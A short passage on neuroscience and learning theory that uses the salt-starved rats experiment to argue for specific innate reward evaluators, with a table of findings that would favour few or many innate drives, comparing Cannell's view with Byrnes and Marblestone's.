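The rats that gnawed a stick because they craved salt are nearly unambiguous evidence for specific innate evaluators. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* rules out imitation, because the rats had never seen another rat near the stick, and a hardwired reaction to the stick, because its connection with salt was arbitrary and they had to learn it.

Curiosity or a wish for control wouldn't have led the animals to expect that salt would now be good, so the value of salt to a body that lacks it must already have been built in. But Cannell's short list of innate biases includes salt. The experiment supports a specific innate evaluator, and it doesn't show whether there are a few such evaluators or thousands.

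Other findings would help to settle the number and the kind:

| Finding | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Animals work to switch on, or switch off, a large share of the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem | Many innate rewards |
| Most of those cell types control muscles, hormones or heart rate, and animals don't care whether they are on | Few rewards and many reflexes |
| Babies with equal exposure to speech and to equally complex sounds still prefer speech | A specific innate drive to attend to people |
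| A simulated animal with a realistic body and one general objective learns to eat, hide and flee within a single lifetime | A few drives with general learning |
| General networks fail, in test after test, at something that newborn animals manage with the same experience | Innate concepts or specialised learning systems |
| A general network learns grammar as well as a child does from the speech that one child hears | General learning of grammar |

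Some of these results would support the view that rewards are innate but concepts are not, as Byrnes and Marblestone expect. The strongest evidence against Cannell's view would be if the simulated animal kept dying before it learned what to avoid, but survived once a few specific fears were built in. Even then, the number of fears it needed would depend on how dangerous its world was and how many mistakes it could survive.
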